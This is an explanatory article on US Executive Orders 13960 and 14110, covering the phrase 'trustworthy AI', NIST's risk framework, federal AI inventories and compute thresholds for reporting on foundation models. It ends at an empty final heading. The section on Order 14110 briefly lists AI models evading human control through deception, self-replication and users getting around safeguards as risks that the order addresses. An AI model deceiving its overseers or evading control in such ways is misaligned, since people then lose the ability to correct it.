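# "Trustworthy AI" in US Executive Orders 13960 and 14110

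## What an executive order does, and how "trustworthy AI" entered US policy

Executive Orders 13960 and 14110 are written instructions from two US presidents to the federal government about artificial intelligence (AI). Both have the word "trustworthy" in their titles. Donald Trump signed the first in December 2020. It set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI. Joe Biden signed the second in October 2023. It covered much more, including some duties for the companies that build the largest AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and left his own in place.

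The phrase "trustworthy AI" predates both orders. In 2019, an expert group in Brussels and the member governments of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, built documents around the phrase, but they meant slightly different things by it. Its effect in an executive order also depends on what such an order can do, which is less than people often assume.

### What an order can and cannot do

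An executive order is a tool for managing the executive branch. Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes it as requiring officials in that branch to take or stop some action on policy or management. The president signs these orders under powers that the Constitution and existing statutes already give him, so they open with a line invoking both and make no new law.

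Trump's first order on AI, the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), ends with general provisions that limit its effect, and Order 13960, in the Federal Register (2020), repeats them almost word for word. Neither order takes away any authority that a statute gives to an agency (a federal department or similar body). Agencies must carry out the orders within existing law and with whatever money Congress has appropriated. Neither order creates a right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officials.

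That last provision matters most to people outside government. Suppose an agency uses software to screen benefit claims, and nobody there can explain why it turned down a particular applicant. Order 13960 requires agencies to keep their AI understandable, but the applicant still cannot sue the agency for breaking the order. She may have a case under another law, such as one on privacy or civil rights, but her claim would then rest on that law. Only the president and the people who answer to him can enforce the order.

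A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one. According to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, part of the official compilation of federal statutes, item (ggg) in a section of a later order revoked Order 14110. A statute is harder to undo because Congress has to repeal it. The guidance, contracts and reports that agencies have already produced under a revoked order do not lapse automatically, so someone has to withdraw them.

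Executive orders tend to be general. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, usually makes them specific by issuing a memorandum that binds agencies. Under Order 13859, for example, OMB had 180 days to publish a draft memorandum on how to approach the regulation of AI, take public comment, and send the final version to the heads of all agencies. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review those powers and send OMB their plans for complying with the memorandum.

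Order 13960 worked in much the same way. Agencies had to follow the nine principles, and OMB's guidance was to govern what that involved. But Trump set a deadline (again 180 days) only for a "roadmap" to the guidance, and left OMB to propose a timetable for the guidance itself.

Biden's order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, was more prescriptive. It told OMB to include minimum risk-management practices in its guidance, apply them to AI that agencies buy, and require public reporting on compliance. After issuing the guidance, OMB had 60 days to develop a way to track agencies' progress and 180 days to develop a way to align their AI contracts with it. The order's instructions to agencies therefore also affect the terms on which private companies sell AI to the government.

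### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have toward something, and trustworthiness is the property that would make that attitude sensible. Either can exist without the other. People may trust a chatbot that invents its sources, or refuse to use a diagnostic tool that has passed every test. A government might increase trust through advertising, but to increase trustworthiness it has to improve its systems or stop using the bad ones.

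Order 13960 mixes trustworthiness with public trust. The word "trustworthy" appears in its title but not in its body. The body uses "public trust" four times and seeks it because the "adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust". The closest phrase to "trustworthy" in the body is "worthy of their trust", which describes AI under the separate principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose systems the order excludes.

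Trump's order aimed to increase trust in AI by making it more trustworthy. Its principles concern things like accuracy, security and monitoring, so it would be unfair to conclude that the order was about public relations. Some philosophers think a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust, and that only the people behind it can deserve trust or fail to deserve it. The order's principles fit that view better than its title, which applies the word "trustworthy" to AI itself, because nearly all of them are things that agencies "shall" do.

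Biden's order says that those who develop and deploy AI must be held to standards against unlawful discrimination and abuse, and that "only then" can Americans trust AI to advance civil rights. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar point in more commercial terms. Its preamble treats trustworthiness as a key factor in whether AI spreads and as something on which firms might compete.

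### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "trustworthy AI" appeared in a European title before it appeared in any of these American texts. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on December 18, 2018, eight weeks before Trump signed Order 13859 on February 11, 2019.

That order uses the word "trustworthy" once. In it, Trump told the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan how the government would help write technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". "Trustworthy" presumably meant something more than "reliable" and "robust", but he did not define it. The order does define "artificial intelligence", but strangely, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is a budget category. That definition suits an order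 mainly about research money and American leadership, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a given program counts as AI.

The Brussels group published its final guidelines on April 8, 2019, after more than 500 comments on the draft. Here the word did get a meaning. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and a system has to meet seven requirements before it merits the name:

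- People can make informed decisions about the system and keep proper oversight of it.
- It is accurate, secure and reliable, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- It respects privacy, and its operators control the quality of the data and who may use them.
- People can trace and explain its decisions, and they know when they are dealing with a machine.
- It meets a standard of fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is open to everyone, including people with disabilities.
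- It does good to society and the environment, with future generations in mind.
- Someone answers for its results, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can get redress.

The guidelines came with an assessment list. Organizations tested it until December 2019, and the group used the results to produce a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. The guidelines were not binding, but *Keep Trusting*, a paper on the philosophy of trust in AI, treats them as the forerunner and inspiration of the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021.

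The OECD's Recommendation followed on May 22, 2019. All 36 members, including the United States, and six other countries signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation's five core principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The text, which the OECD revised in 2023 and 2024, now defines five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "trustworthy". Read strictly, the principles are for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", which assumes that readers can already identify trustworthy AI. With no other definition in the text, readers have in practice taken the principles as the definition.

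Unlike a treaty, a Recommendation is not legally binding, so the endorsement committed the Trump administration to little. Still, four years before Biden's order, a Republican administration had endorsed a text on trustworthy AI that included human rights and fairness.

Congress acted last, passing the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as one division of the annual defense authorization act, which became law on January 1, 2021. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) includes among the Initiative's purposes US leadership over other countries in developing and using "trustworthy" AI, in companies as well as in government. The chapter opens with eleven definitions, including ones for "community college" and "K-12 education", but again none for "trustworthy".

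This time, though, Congress gave NIST the job of supplying it. In a companion section of the U.S. Code, it told NIST to work on a voluntary risk management framework within two years and to "establish common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness". Congress also listed a dozen of those aspects, including explainability, safety, fairness and ethics. Because these instructions are in a statute, they did not depend on who was president.

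### What NIST put into the word

NIST started from existing lists. Its draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (October 2021) matched the OECD principles, the EU requirements and the nine principles of Order 13960 to NIST's own proposed categories. Some of the matches were loose. The OECD and EU lists both name fairness, but Order 13960 has no principle of that name, and the closest one NIST could put in the same group was "Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values".

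NIST released the finished AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. It contains seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) explains roughly as follows:

- Valid and reliable: there is objective evidence that the system does the job it is meant for, and it goes on doing it without failing. NIST treats this as the base for all the others.
- Safe: used under defined conditions, the system does not put life, health, property or the environment in danger.
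- Secure and resilient: it can resist attacks, such as tampering with its training data or theft of the model, and it recovers from unexpected events or at least fails gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can find out about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: one can learn how the system reached an output, and also what the output means for the person using it.
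- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects people's control over their own information, for example by collecting less of it.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: developers and users look for bias in the data, in the computation and in human judgment, bearing in mind that it can arise without anyone's being prejudiced.

This is far more than any earlier US text had offered, but it is not a test that a system can pass or fail, because NIST sets no thresholds and leaves the choice of measures to human judgment. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and where data are sparse, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect fairness. NIST says that analysis can identify such conflicts, but that resolving them depends on the values involved. One agency could therefore choose an accurate but opaque model while another chose a less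 accurate one that was easier to interpret, and both could cite the framework. NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is in tension with the advice to trade one characteristic for another.

The framework is also not binding by itself, since Congress asked for voluntary guidance. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), which would serve little purpose if agencies already had to use the framework. However, Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures incorporating NIST's framework into legal requirements by referring AI companies to it.

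NIST has been rewriting the framework but has not replaced it. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Of the seven characteristics, fairness seems the most likely to change, since NIST explains it in terms of equality and equity. The main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.0 as "being revised" and still offers it for download. NIST also still uses the word "trustworthy", as in its April 7, 2026 concept note for a supplement on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure".

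### The legal definition of AI

The Act of 2021 defined "artificial intelligence," in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Under this definition, the system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive its environment, turns these perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to form options for information or action.

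That definition is broad enough that it arguably covers both a program that scores loan applications and a large language model. Biden adopted it for Order 14110 by citing the section, and later orders use it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* also quotes it, but notes that some agencies, including NIST, have their own definitions.

The US statutory definition of AI is slightly dated. The OECD counts the United States among the jurisdictions that use its definition of an AI system, but it changed that definition on November 8, 2023, nine days after Biden signed his order. The new version allows objectives to be implicit as well as explicit, and adds "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that it covers generative AI. The US statute still uses the phrase "human-defined objectives" and does not mention content. Biden's order addressed the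 omission of content by defining "generative AI" separately.

Trump signed Order 13960 a few weeks before the Act became law, so the order could not use the Act's definition. It instead takes the definition in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 as a "reference point" and leaves OMB to supply any further definitions agencies need.

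## Executive Order 13960: nine principles for the government's own AI

Trump signed Order 13960 on December 3, 2020, a month after he lost the presidential election and seven weeks before he left office. *Executive Order 13960* (2020) opens by arguing that AI can make government cheaper and better, and says agencies already use it to combat fraud, model the weather and process grant applications. Because adoption depends on public trust, the order says, agencies must use AI in ways that foster that trust and protect privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and "American values".

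In this argument, public trust is a means of increasing the government's use of AI. The Trump White House's public summary of the order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, lists "accelerating Federal adoption of AI" first among the order's aims and public trust third. The order cites no evidence that distrust was slowing agencies' adoption of AI, but the claim is plausible. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on interviews with federal technologists, lists low public trust among the obstacles to adoption, along with a shortage of skilled staff, a cautious culture, and procurement and funding problems.

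### The nine principles

Since the order never defines "trustworthy", its nine principles have to do the defining. Section 3 attaches a duty to each:

1. Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values: agencies must obey the Constitution and other law, including privacy and civil rights law, and show "due respect" for national values, which the order does not list.
2. Purposeful and performance-driven: they must look for opportunities to use AI where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks and they can assess and manage those risks.
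3. Accurate, reliable, and effective: they must keep each application to the uses its developers trained it for, and make sure that it works.
4. Safe, secure, and resilient: they must protect applications from failure and from people who try to manipulate them.
5. Understandable: experts, users and others must be able to understand well enough how an application operates and what comes out of it.
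6. Responsible and traceable: agencies must assign human roles clearly and use each application as intended. They should also document its design, inputs and outputs.
7. Regularly monitored: they must test applications against the principles, and should have a way to switch off any that go wrong.
8. Transparent: they must disclose relevant information about their use of AI to Congress and the public, among others.
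9. Accountable: they must enforce safeguards, audit their own compliance and train the staff involved.

The second principle is an odd part of a definition of trustworthiness, because an agency's search for ways to use a system does not make the system more trustworthy. The cost-benefit condition has some bearing on trustworthiness, but the duty is to find uses for AI, which fits the order's opening argument better than its title.

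The order's wording is firmest on accuracy and safety, which agencies "shall ensure" without exception, though it sets no error rate or other threshold. The wording is looser for the duties that would let someone outside the agency find out what a system does. Applications must be understandable to people "as appropriate". Agencies "should" keep documentation, "as appropriate and to the extent practicable", and must disclose information "to the extent practicable".

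Some looseness is sensible. For example, if an agency published the exact signs its fraud software looks for, fraudsters would avoid them. But the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate or practicable, so the agency that owned the system decided until OMB issued guidance. The order is also inconsistent about how strongly the principles bind. Section 2 directs agencies to "be guided by" them, while section 3 directs agencies to "adhere to" them.

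### What the order covers

The order binds only federal agencies. It affects companies only when they build or sell AI for an agency. It covers new and existing AI systems, whether they stand alone or form part of a larger system, and whether agencies buy them or develop them in-house. It also covers training data and the outputs that officials use in making decisions.

The exclusions are large, though. The order leaves out the Defense Department and agencies that lie wholly within the intelligence community. It also leaves out independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. For the remaining agencies, it exempts three kinds of AI:

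- AI in defense or national security systems, "in whole or in part". The agency itself may determine that a system counts as one.
- AI inside common commercial products, for which the order's examples are word processors and map navigation.
- AI research and development, although the principles "should inform" research aimed at future government use.

The exemption for commercial products is less suitable now than it was in 2020, when it covered things like autocorrect. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) point out in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* that ChatGPT might now count as a common commercial product, and that an agency's reliance on it could matter a great deal depending on the use.

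### How the order would deal with a fraud detector

Section 5 sets out the order's main mechanism, the AI use-case inventory, which is a yearly list of an agency's current and planned AI applications. A benefits agency's inventory might include, for example, software it bought to score claims for signs of fraud, which its staff use to investigate the highest-scoring claims.

The agency first has to decide whether the software belongs in the inventory. The order covers the software because it supports decisions about benefits and is neither research nor an everyday office product. But the inventory includes only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, so if the agency considers its fraud-detection methods sensitive, it can leave the software out. The next step may then not apply either, because the order makes it part of the inventory.

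If the agency does list the software, it must then check it against the order. Suppose it finds that the vendor trained the software on claims from working-age people, while the agency also uses it on pensioners' claims, and that caseworkers cannot tell why a claim scored highly. The software would then fail the third principle and probably the fifth.

Within 120 days of completing the inventory, the agency must have a plan, approved by a designated official, to bring the software into line or retire it. The agency must then "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels". Section 5 does not require it to stop using the software in the meantime, so a pensioner could face a wrongful investigation ten months after the inventory while the agency was still on schedule.

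She would also have trouble finding out why. The agency must publish its inventory within 120 days, as far as practicable, but the order does not require it to publish the plan. The order also does not provide for an outside check on whether the agency assessed its software honestly.

### The calendar

Most of the outcomes below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The dates for inventories and plans are based on the assumption that the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agencies' technology chiefs, finished its criteria on time.

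| Step | Due under the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies name a responsible official | January 2, 2021 | All 23 agencies that GAO reviewed had one by September 2023 |
| Council publishes criteria for inventories | February 1, 2021 | Missed: the guidance came out in October 2021 |
| OMB posts a roadmap for its policy guidance | June 1, 2021 | Missed: GAO eventually accepted Order 14110, of October 2023, as the roadmap |
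| Agencies complete their first inventories | July 31, 2021 | The Council's guidance moved the date to March 22, 2022 |
| Agencies make plans to fix or retire AI | November 28, 2021 | The date moved to August 2022, and 10 of 20 agencies had a full plan by September 2023 |

Only the first of these dates fell while Trump was still president. The missed deadlines are therefore better evidence of how the Biden administration treated an order it inherited than of how the Trump administration would have treated its own.

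OMB's delay probably did the most harm, because its guidance was supposed to explain what the principles required in practice. Congress had separately directed OMB, in the AI in Government Act of December 2020, to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI within 270 days, by September 2021. OMB had only a draft in November 2023. It issued memorandum M-24-10 in 2024, under Biden's order, and in May of that year GAO found that OMB had met most of the requirement but had not yet given agencies a template for the plans the Act required them to write. For over three years, each agency had to decide for itself what "sufficiently understandable" meant.

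GAO recommended that OMB post the overdue roadmap that Trump's order had required. OMB disagreed, saying that Biden's Order 14110, which listed OMB's tasks with deadlines, had superseded that duty. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented based on Order 14110, which came more than two years after the roadmap was due.

### What agencies did

Lawrence and her colleagues at Stanford went through the order line by line and looked for public evidence that someone had carried out each instruction. They did most of the work in October and November 2022 and first released their findings that December. They could verify that two of the 16 requirements had been met: the criteria for inventories, and an AI track in a fellowship program that brings outside experts into government. They judged that two others, OMB's roadmap and the publication of inventories, had not been met, and they could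 not tell whether the remaining 12 had been.

The low count of two out of 16 includes only what outsiders could confirm, and several of the twelve requirements could be met without publishing anything. One of these was naming a responsible official. GAO, which could ask agencies directly, found that every agency in its review had named one.

The Stanford findings on inventories are stronger evidence, since agencies were supposed to make those public. Lawrence and colleagues looked for inventories from 220 agencies and sub-agencies, using web searches, the agencies' own sites and a central government site. They found none for 168, or 76 percent, though many of these are tiny and may have had no AI to list. The share without one was 62 percent among 125 bodies with more than 400 employees, and 47 percent among 49 that an earlier survey had found using or considering AI. The last figure is the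 fairest, because those bodies were the most likely to have AI to report. Even so, the researchers counted a sub-agency as missing if its parent department's inventory listed none of its systems, and some of those systems may have been exempt.

The inventories that did exist had gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted the facial recognition system that its agency Customs and Border Protection uses on travelers, even though the agency has a public website about it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no AI, although the earlier survey had found some there.

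GAO reviewed fewer and larger agencies, 23 in all, through December 2023 and found better results. Twenty agencies had prepared inventories, and 18 had published one. The inventories listed 1,241 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, of which only about 200 were in use. NASA had the most entries (390), followed by the Commerce Department (285). Agencies made 888 of the entries public and treated the other 353 as sensitive or did not disclose them.

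GAO found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories. Thirteen agencies had omitted required information, and nine had included a total of 277 research projects, which the order exempts. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

A year after the deadline, 10 of the 20 agencies had a full plan to fix or retire AI that did not comply with the order, two had a partial plan, and eight had none. In mid-2024 updates, GAO still listed its recommendation on these plans as open for six of the eight, including the health and homeland security departments. GAO checked whether plans existed but did not report how many systems agencies had retired, so its review does not show whether any agency retired a system because of the order.

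### Why agencies fell short

Some of the agencies' explanations are reasonable. Commerce and Interior told GAO that they had no plan because their AI already complied with the order. Four others said that they had started work on a plan or intended to, and the General Services Administration was waiting for a new order and OMB memorandum that it expected soon. Agencies blamed errors in their inventories on staff mistakes and differing interpretations of the instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs had listed the stage of some of its AI as "FDA approved" because none of the options on the form fit and there was no "other".

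Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of technical staff and committed leadership, and say vague instructions made the problem worse. The order did not make clear whether sub-agencies should file separately, or whether an agency without AI had to say so. The researchers also acknowledge that agencies may have put less effort into an order from a president who was about to leave office.

These causes are hard to separate, but lack of capacity cannot be the only one. After the Stanford findings came out, eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. For at least some of them, the obstacle seems to have been a lack of attention.

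### What the inventories show, and what they leave out

By 2025 the inventories had grown to more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies, according to Brookings, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total in each of those years. Law enforcement made up 54 percent of the Justice Department's entries, and health and medical services made up 45 percent of those from Veterans Affairs.

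These totals are a poor measure of how fast the government's use of AI has grown. The Brookings figures imply roughly 700 uses in 2023, fewer than the 888 public ones GAO counted for fiscal year 2022. Agencies probably changed what they listed rather than cutting back on AI. Brookings attributes some of the later growth to clearer reporting instructions from OMB.

An inventory also gives every entry the same weight. A chatbot that answers staff questions about building security counts as one use, as would a system that screens millions of benefit claims. Agencies report on themselves, and many entries lack a permanent identifier, so it is hard to track a system from year to year. The 2025 lists omit the defense and sensitive systems that the order excludes, as well as AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Trump set up in 2025.

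Being on the list does not show that a system is trustworthy. To address this, OMB later required agencies to flag their most consequential systems and report on testing, monitoring and appeals. In 2024 agencies flagged 351 uses as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, under a narrower definition, they flagged 445 as "high-impact", about 12 percent of the total. Among the entries Brookings could match across the two years, 32 had lost their flag, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. More than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

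A claimant might therefore learn from an inventory that her benefits agency uses a fraud detector, but she would be unlikely to learn how often it is wrong.

### What Congress put into statute

Congress took up parts of the order in the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense authorization act. The AI Act treated the order's principles very differently from its inventory.

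The *Advancing American AI Act* (2022), as it appears in the U.S. Code, requires OMB only to "consider" the nine principles when it writes the guidance already required by the AI in Government Act. OMB must also consider a national security commission's recommendations and advice from industry, academia and civil liberties experts. It could consider all nine principles without adopting any. Congress therefore included the principles in statute but did not require agencies to follow them, and that duty still comes only from the order.

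The Act's inventory requirement is much firmer. OMB must require the head of each agency to prepare and maintain an inventory, share it with other agencies and make it public, again "to the extent practicable". Like the order, the Act exempts the Defense Department, but its definition of "agency" includes the independent regulators that the order leaves out. The requirement runs for five years from early 2023, so it will lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

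Order 13960 gives its inventory force by requiring agencies to check listed systems against the principles and to fix or retire those that fail. Congress left both requirements out of the Act's inventory section. If a president revoked the order, the benefits agency would still have to list its fraud detector, but the Act would not require it to change the software.

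## Executive Order 14110: rules for agencies and AI developers

Biden signed Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He began the text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), by claiming that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Trump had opened his 2020 order with what AI could do for the government, and treated public distrust as the obstacle to using it. Biden listed harms that careless use could make worse, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job losses and threats to national security, and argued that the country had to reduce these risks to get the benefits of AI.

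Biden then set out eight principles. AI must be safe and secure, which he said requires testing before use and monitoring afterward. The government should promote innovation and competition, partly by attracting foreign experts and by stopping dominant firms from shutting out small ones. Workers should have a say in how AI changes their jobs, including through collective bargaining. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights. Companies that use AI must still obey consumer protection law. Agencies must protect privacy and civil liberties. The government should manage the risks of its own AI and hire people who understand it. The United States should work with other countries, including its competitors, on safeguards.

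Biden did not rank the principles, but he listed safety and security first, and the section on them contains all of the order's duties for AI developers. Most of the rest of the order consists of instructions to agencies. As in Trump's order, "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden only "encouraged" to use their powers.

### Where the order uses "trustworthy"

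Section 3 of the order has 33 definition entries, including ones for "omics" and "self-healing network", but none for "trustworthy", "safe" or "secure".

The body of the order uses "trustworthy" five times, not counting a citation of the title of Trump's order. Four are in section 4.1(a), where Biden told NIST to write guidelines for developing and testing "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The fifth is in section 5.2(a), on funding research toward "safe, responsible, fair, privacy-protecting, and trustworthy AI systems". "Trustworthiness" appears twice, in instructions about guidelines and international standards.

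Biden seems to have used "trustworthy" more loosely than NIST did in its AI Risk Management Framework, for whatever good qualities the other adjectives had missed. He cited the framework repeatedly and told NIST to extend it to generative AI. But safety, security, fairness and privacy are all among NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, so if Biden had meant the word in NIST's sense, the order's title would repeat itself and section 5.2(a) would do so even more.

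Under Executive Order 14110, developers' duties depend mainly on how much computing power they use, and agencies' duties depend mainly on whether their AI affects people's rights or safety. None of the order's duties depends on deciding whether a system is trustworthy.

### Which models companies had to report

Section 4.2 concerns "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels). They have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are useful in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

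The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses. This rule is sensible because users sometimes get around safeguards.

The definition is hard to apply in advance, though, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Biden wanted reports from companies still planning their models, so he told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim thresholds based on computing power. Commerce kept most of those thresholds in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024).

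| What triggers a report | Order 14110 | Commerce's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | Left for a separate survey |
| Having a large computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, in one or more data centers |

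A developer training a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the training text. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to run the token through the model, and the other four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Each token therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² operations, and dividing 10²⁶ by that number gives about 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens. A model a tenth of the size would need ten times as much text to reach the threshold.

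The result depends on how one counts operations. Commerce specified that a multiplication followed by an addition is two operations. If it had counted the pair as one, the developer could have used about 33 trillion tokens before it had to report. A cluster at the order's threshold would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and real clusters run slower.

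Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. A company might train a smaller model to be very good at hacking and stay under the threshold, while a much larger model might be harmless. But a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, which makes the proxy practical. The lower threshold for biological models also partly accounts for small, specialized models that could be dangerous.

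A company above the threshold had to give the government three kinds of information:

- what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected them;
- how the model did in "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and what the company had done about the results.

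Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, the company had to report any it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The rule it proposed that September would have made reporting quarterly. In a notice due on April 15, for example, a company would have listed everything above a threshold that it planned to do until October 15. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

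### How Biden changed the rules for agencies

Section 10 covers the government's own use of AI, the subject of Trump's order. Biden's order builds on Trump's and mentions it twice. A new Chief AI Officer in each agency would take on the responsibilities Trump had given to a designated official, and OMB would "update or replace" the guidance for inventories. Biden neither repeated nor withdrew Trump's nine principles, so agencies now had those as well as the eight in Biden's order. He also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright, and told them to limit access to particular services based on their risks.

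OMB set out the practical details in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum known as M-24-10, which it issued on March 28, the deadline Biden had set. The memorandum covered the Defense Department and independent regulators, which Trump's order had left out, but exempted national security systems. Its risk-management rules also did not apply to intelligence agencies.

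Those rules applied to AI whose output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action affecting people's rights or safety. The benefits agency's fraud detector would probably have met that test if caseworkers relied on its scores to decide whom to investigate. The agency would then have had to do several things that Trump's order left vague or did not mention.

The agency would have had to write an impact assessment setting out the software's purpose, its expected benefits and risks, and whether the training data were representative. A careful assessment would have revealed that the data lacked pensioners. The agency would also have had to test the software in realistic conditions, compare its accuracy across groups, such as people of different ages, and have the results reviewed by someone who had not helped develop the software. If the software contributed to a decision against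 a pensioner, the agency would have had to tell her and, where practicable, let her appeal to a human.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. This was the biggest change from Order 13960, which let agencies keep using noncompliant AI while they worked on a plan to fix it.

An agency did not always have to meet the deadline. OMB could extend it by up to one year. The Chief AI Officer, who worked for the agency that wanted to use the software, could decide that the scores were not a principal basis for decisions, or could waive a practice that would cause "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allowed, publish a summary, which gave outsiders a better chance of noticing it. The pensioner also had no right to opt out, because OMB exempted fraud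 detection from that requirement.

M-24-10 gave agencies a much clearer idea of what trustworthy AI involved than either order did, without relying on the word "trustworthy". It only encouraged agencies to keep developing practices consistent with the principles in Trump's order. OMB later rescinded and replaced the memorandum.

### What agencies had done by January 2025

Executive Order 14110 directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). In January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. Nine months later, the White House's *Key AI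 Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year on schedule.

Agencies had missed most of the early deadlines in Order 13960. Biden's Order 14110 had some advantages over it. Biden stayed in office for almost fifteen months after signing his order, while Trump had only seven weeks left after signing his. Biden also set up a White House council under his deputy chief of staff to coordinate the work.

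The claim of a perfect record needs some caution. The administration assessed itself and published the result six days before a presidential election. Many of the actions were also modest. For instance, Biden had told Commerce to "propose" rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, so Commerce could complete that task without any rule taking effect. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) quoted the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which said agencies had spent the year on "guidelines, memos, and reports".

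Some results were more concrete. According to the White House, companies had reported their red-team results, training plans and computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The government had hired over 250 AI practitioners and given more than 150 research teams access to computing and other AI resources. The health department had finalized a rule requiring transparency about algorithms in certified health software. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within Commerce that the order does not mention, had begun testing major models before release under agreements with two leading developers.

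In October 2024 Biden also issued the national security memorandum that section 4.8 had called for. *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024) covered the defense and intelligence systems that M-24-10 had exempted.

Other work was unfinished when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Commerce had taken comments on its reporting rule until October 11, 2024, but had not issued a final version. According to Harris and Jaikaran's calendar, agencies had until January 22, 2025, to review their data for material that could help someone build weapons, and OMB had until June 2025 to issue guidance on labeling the government's own digital content. Biden had also wanted four new AI research institutes by April 2025, but the White House had reported two by October 2024.

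### Arguments for and against the order

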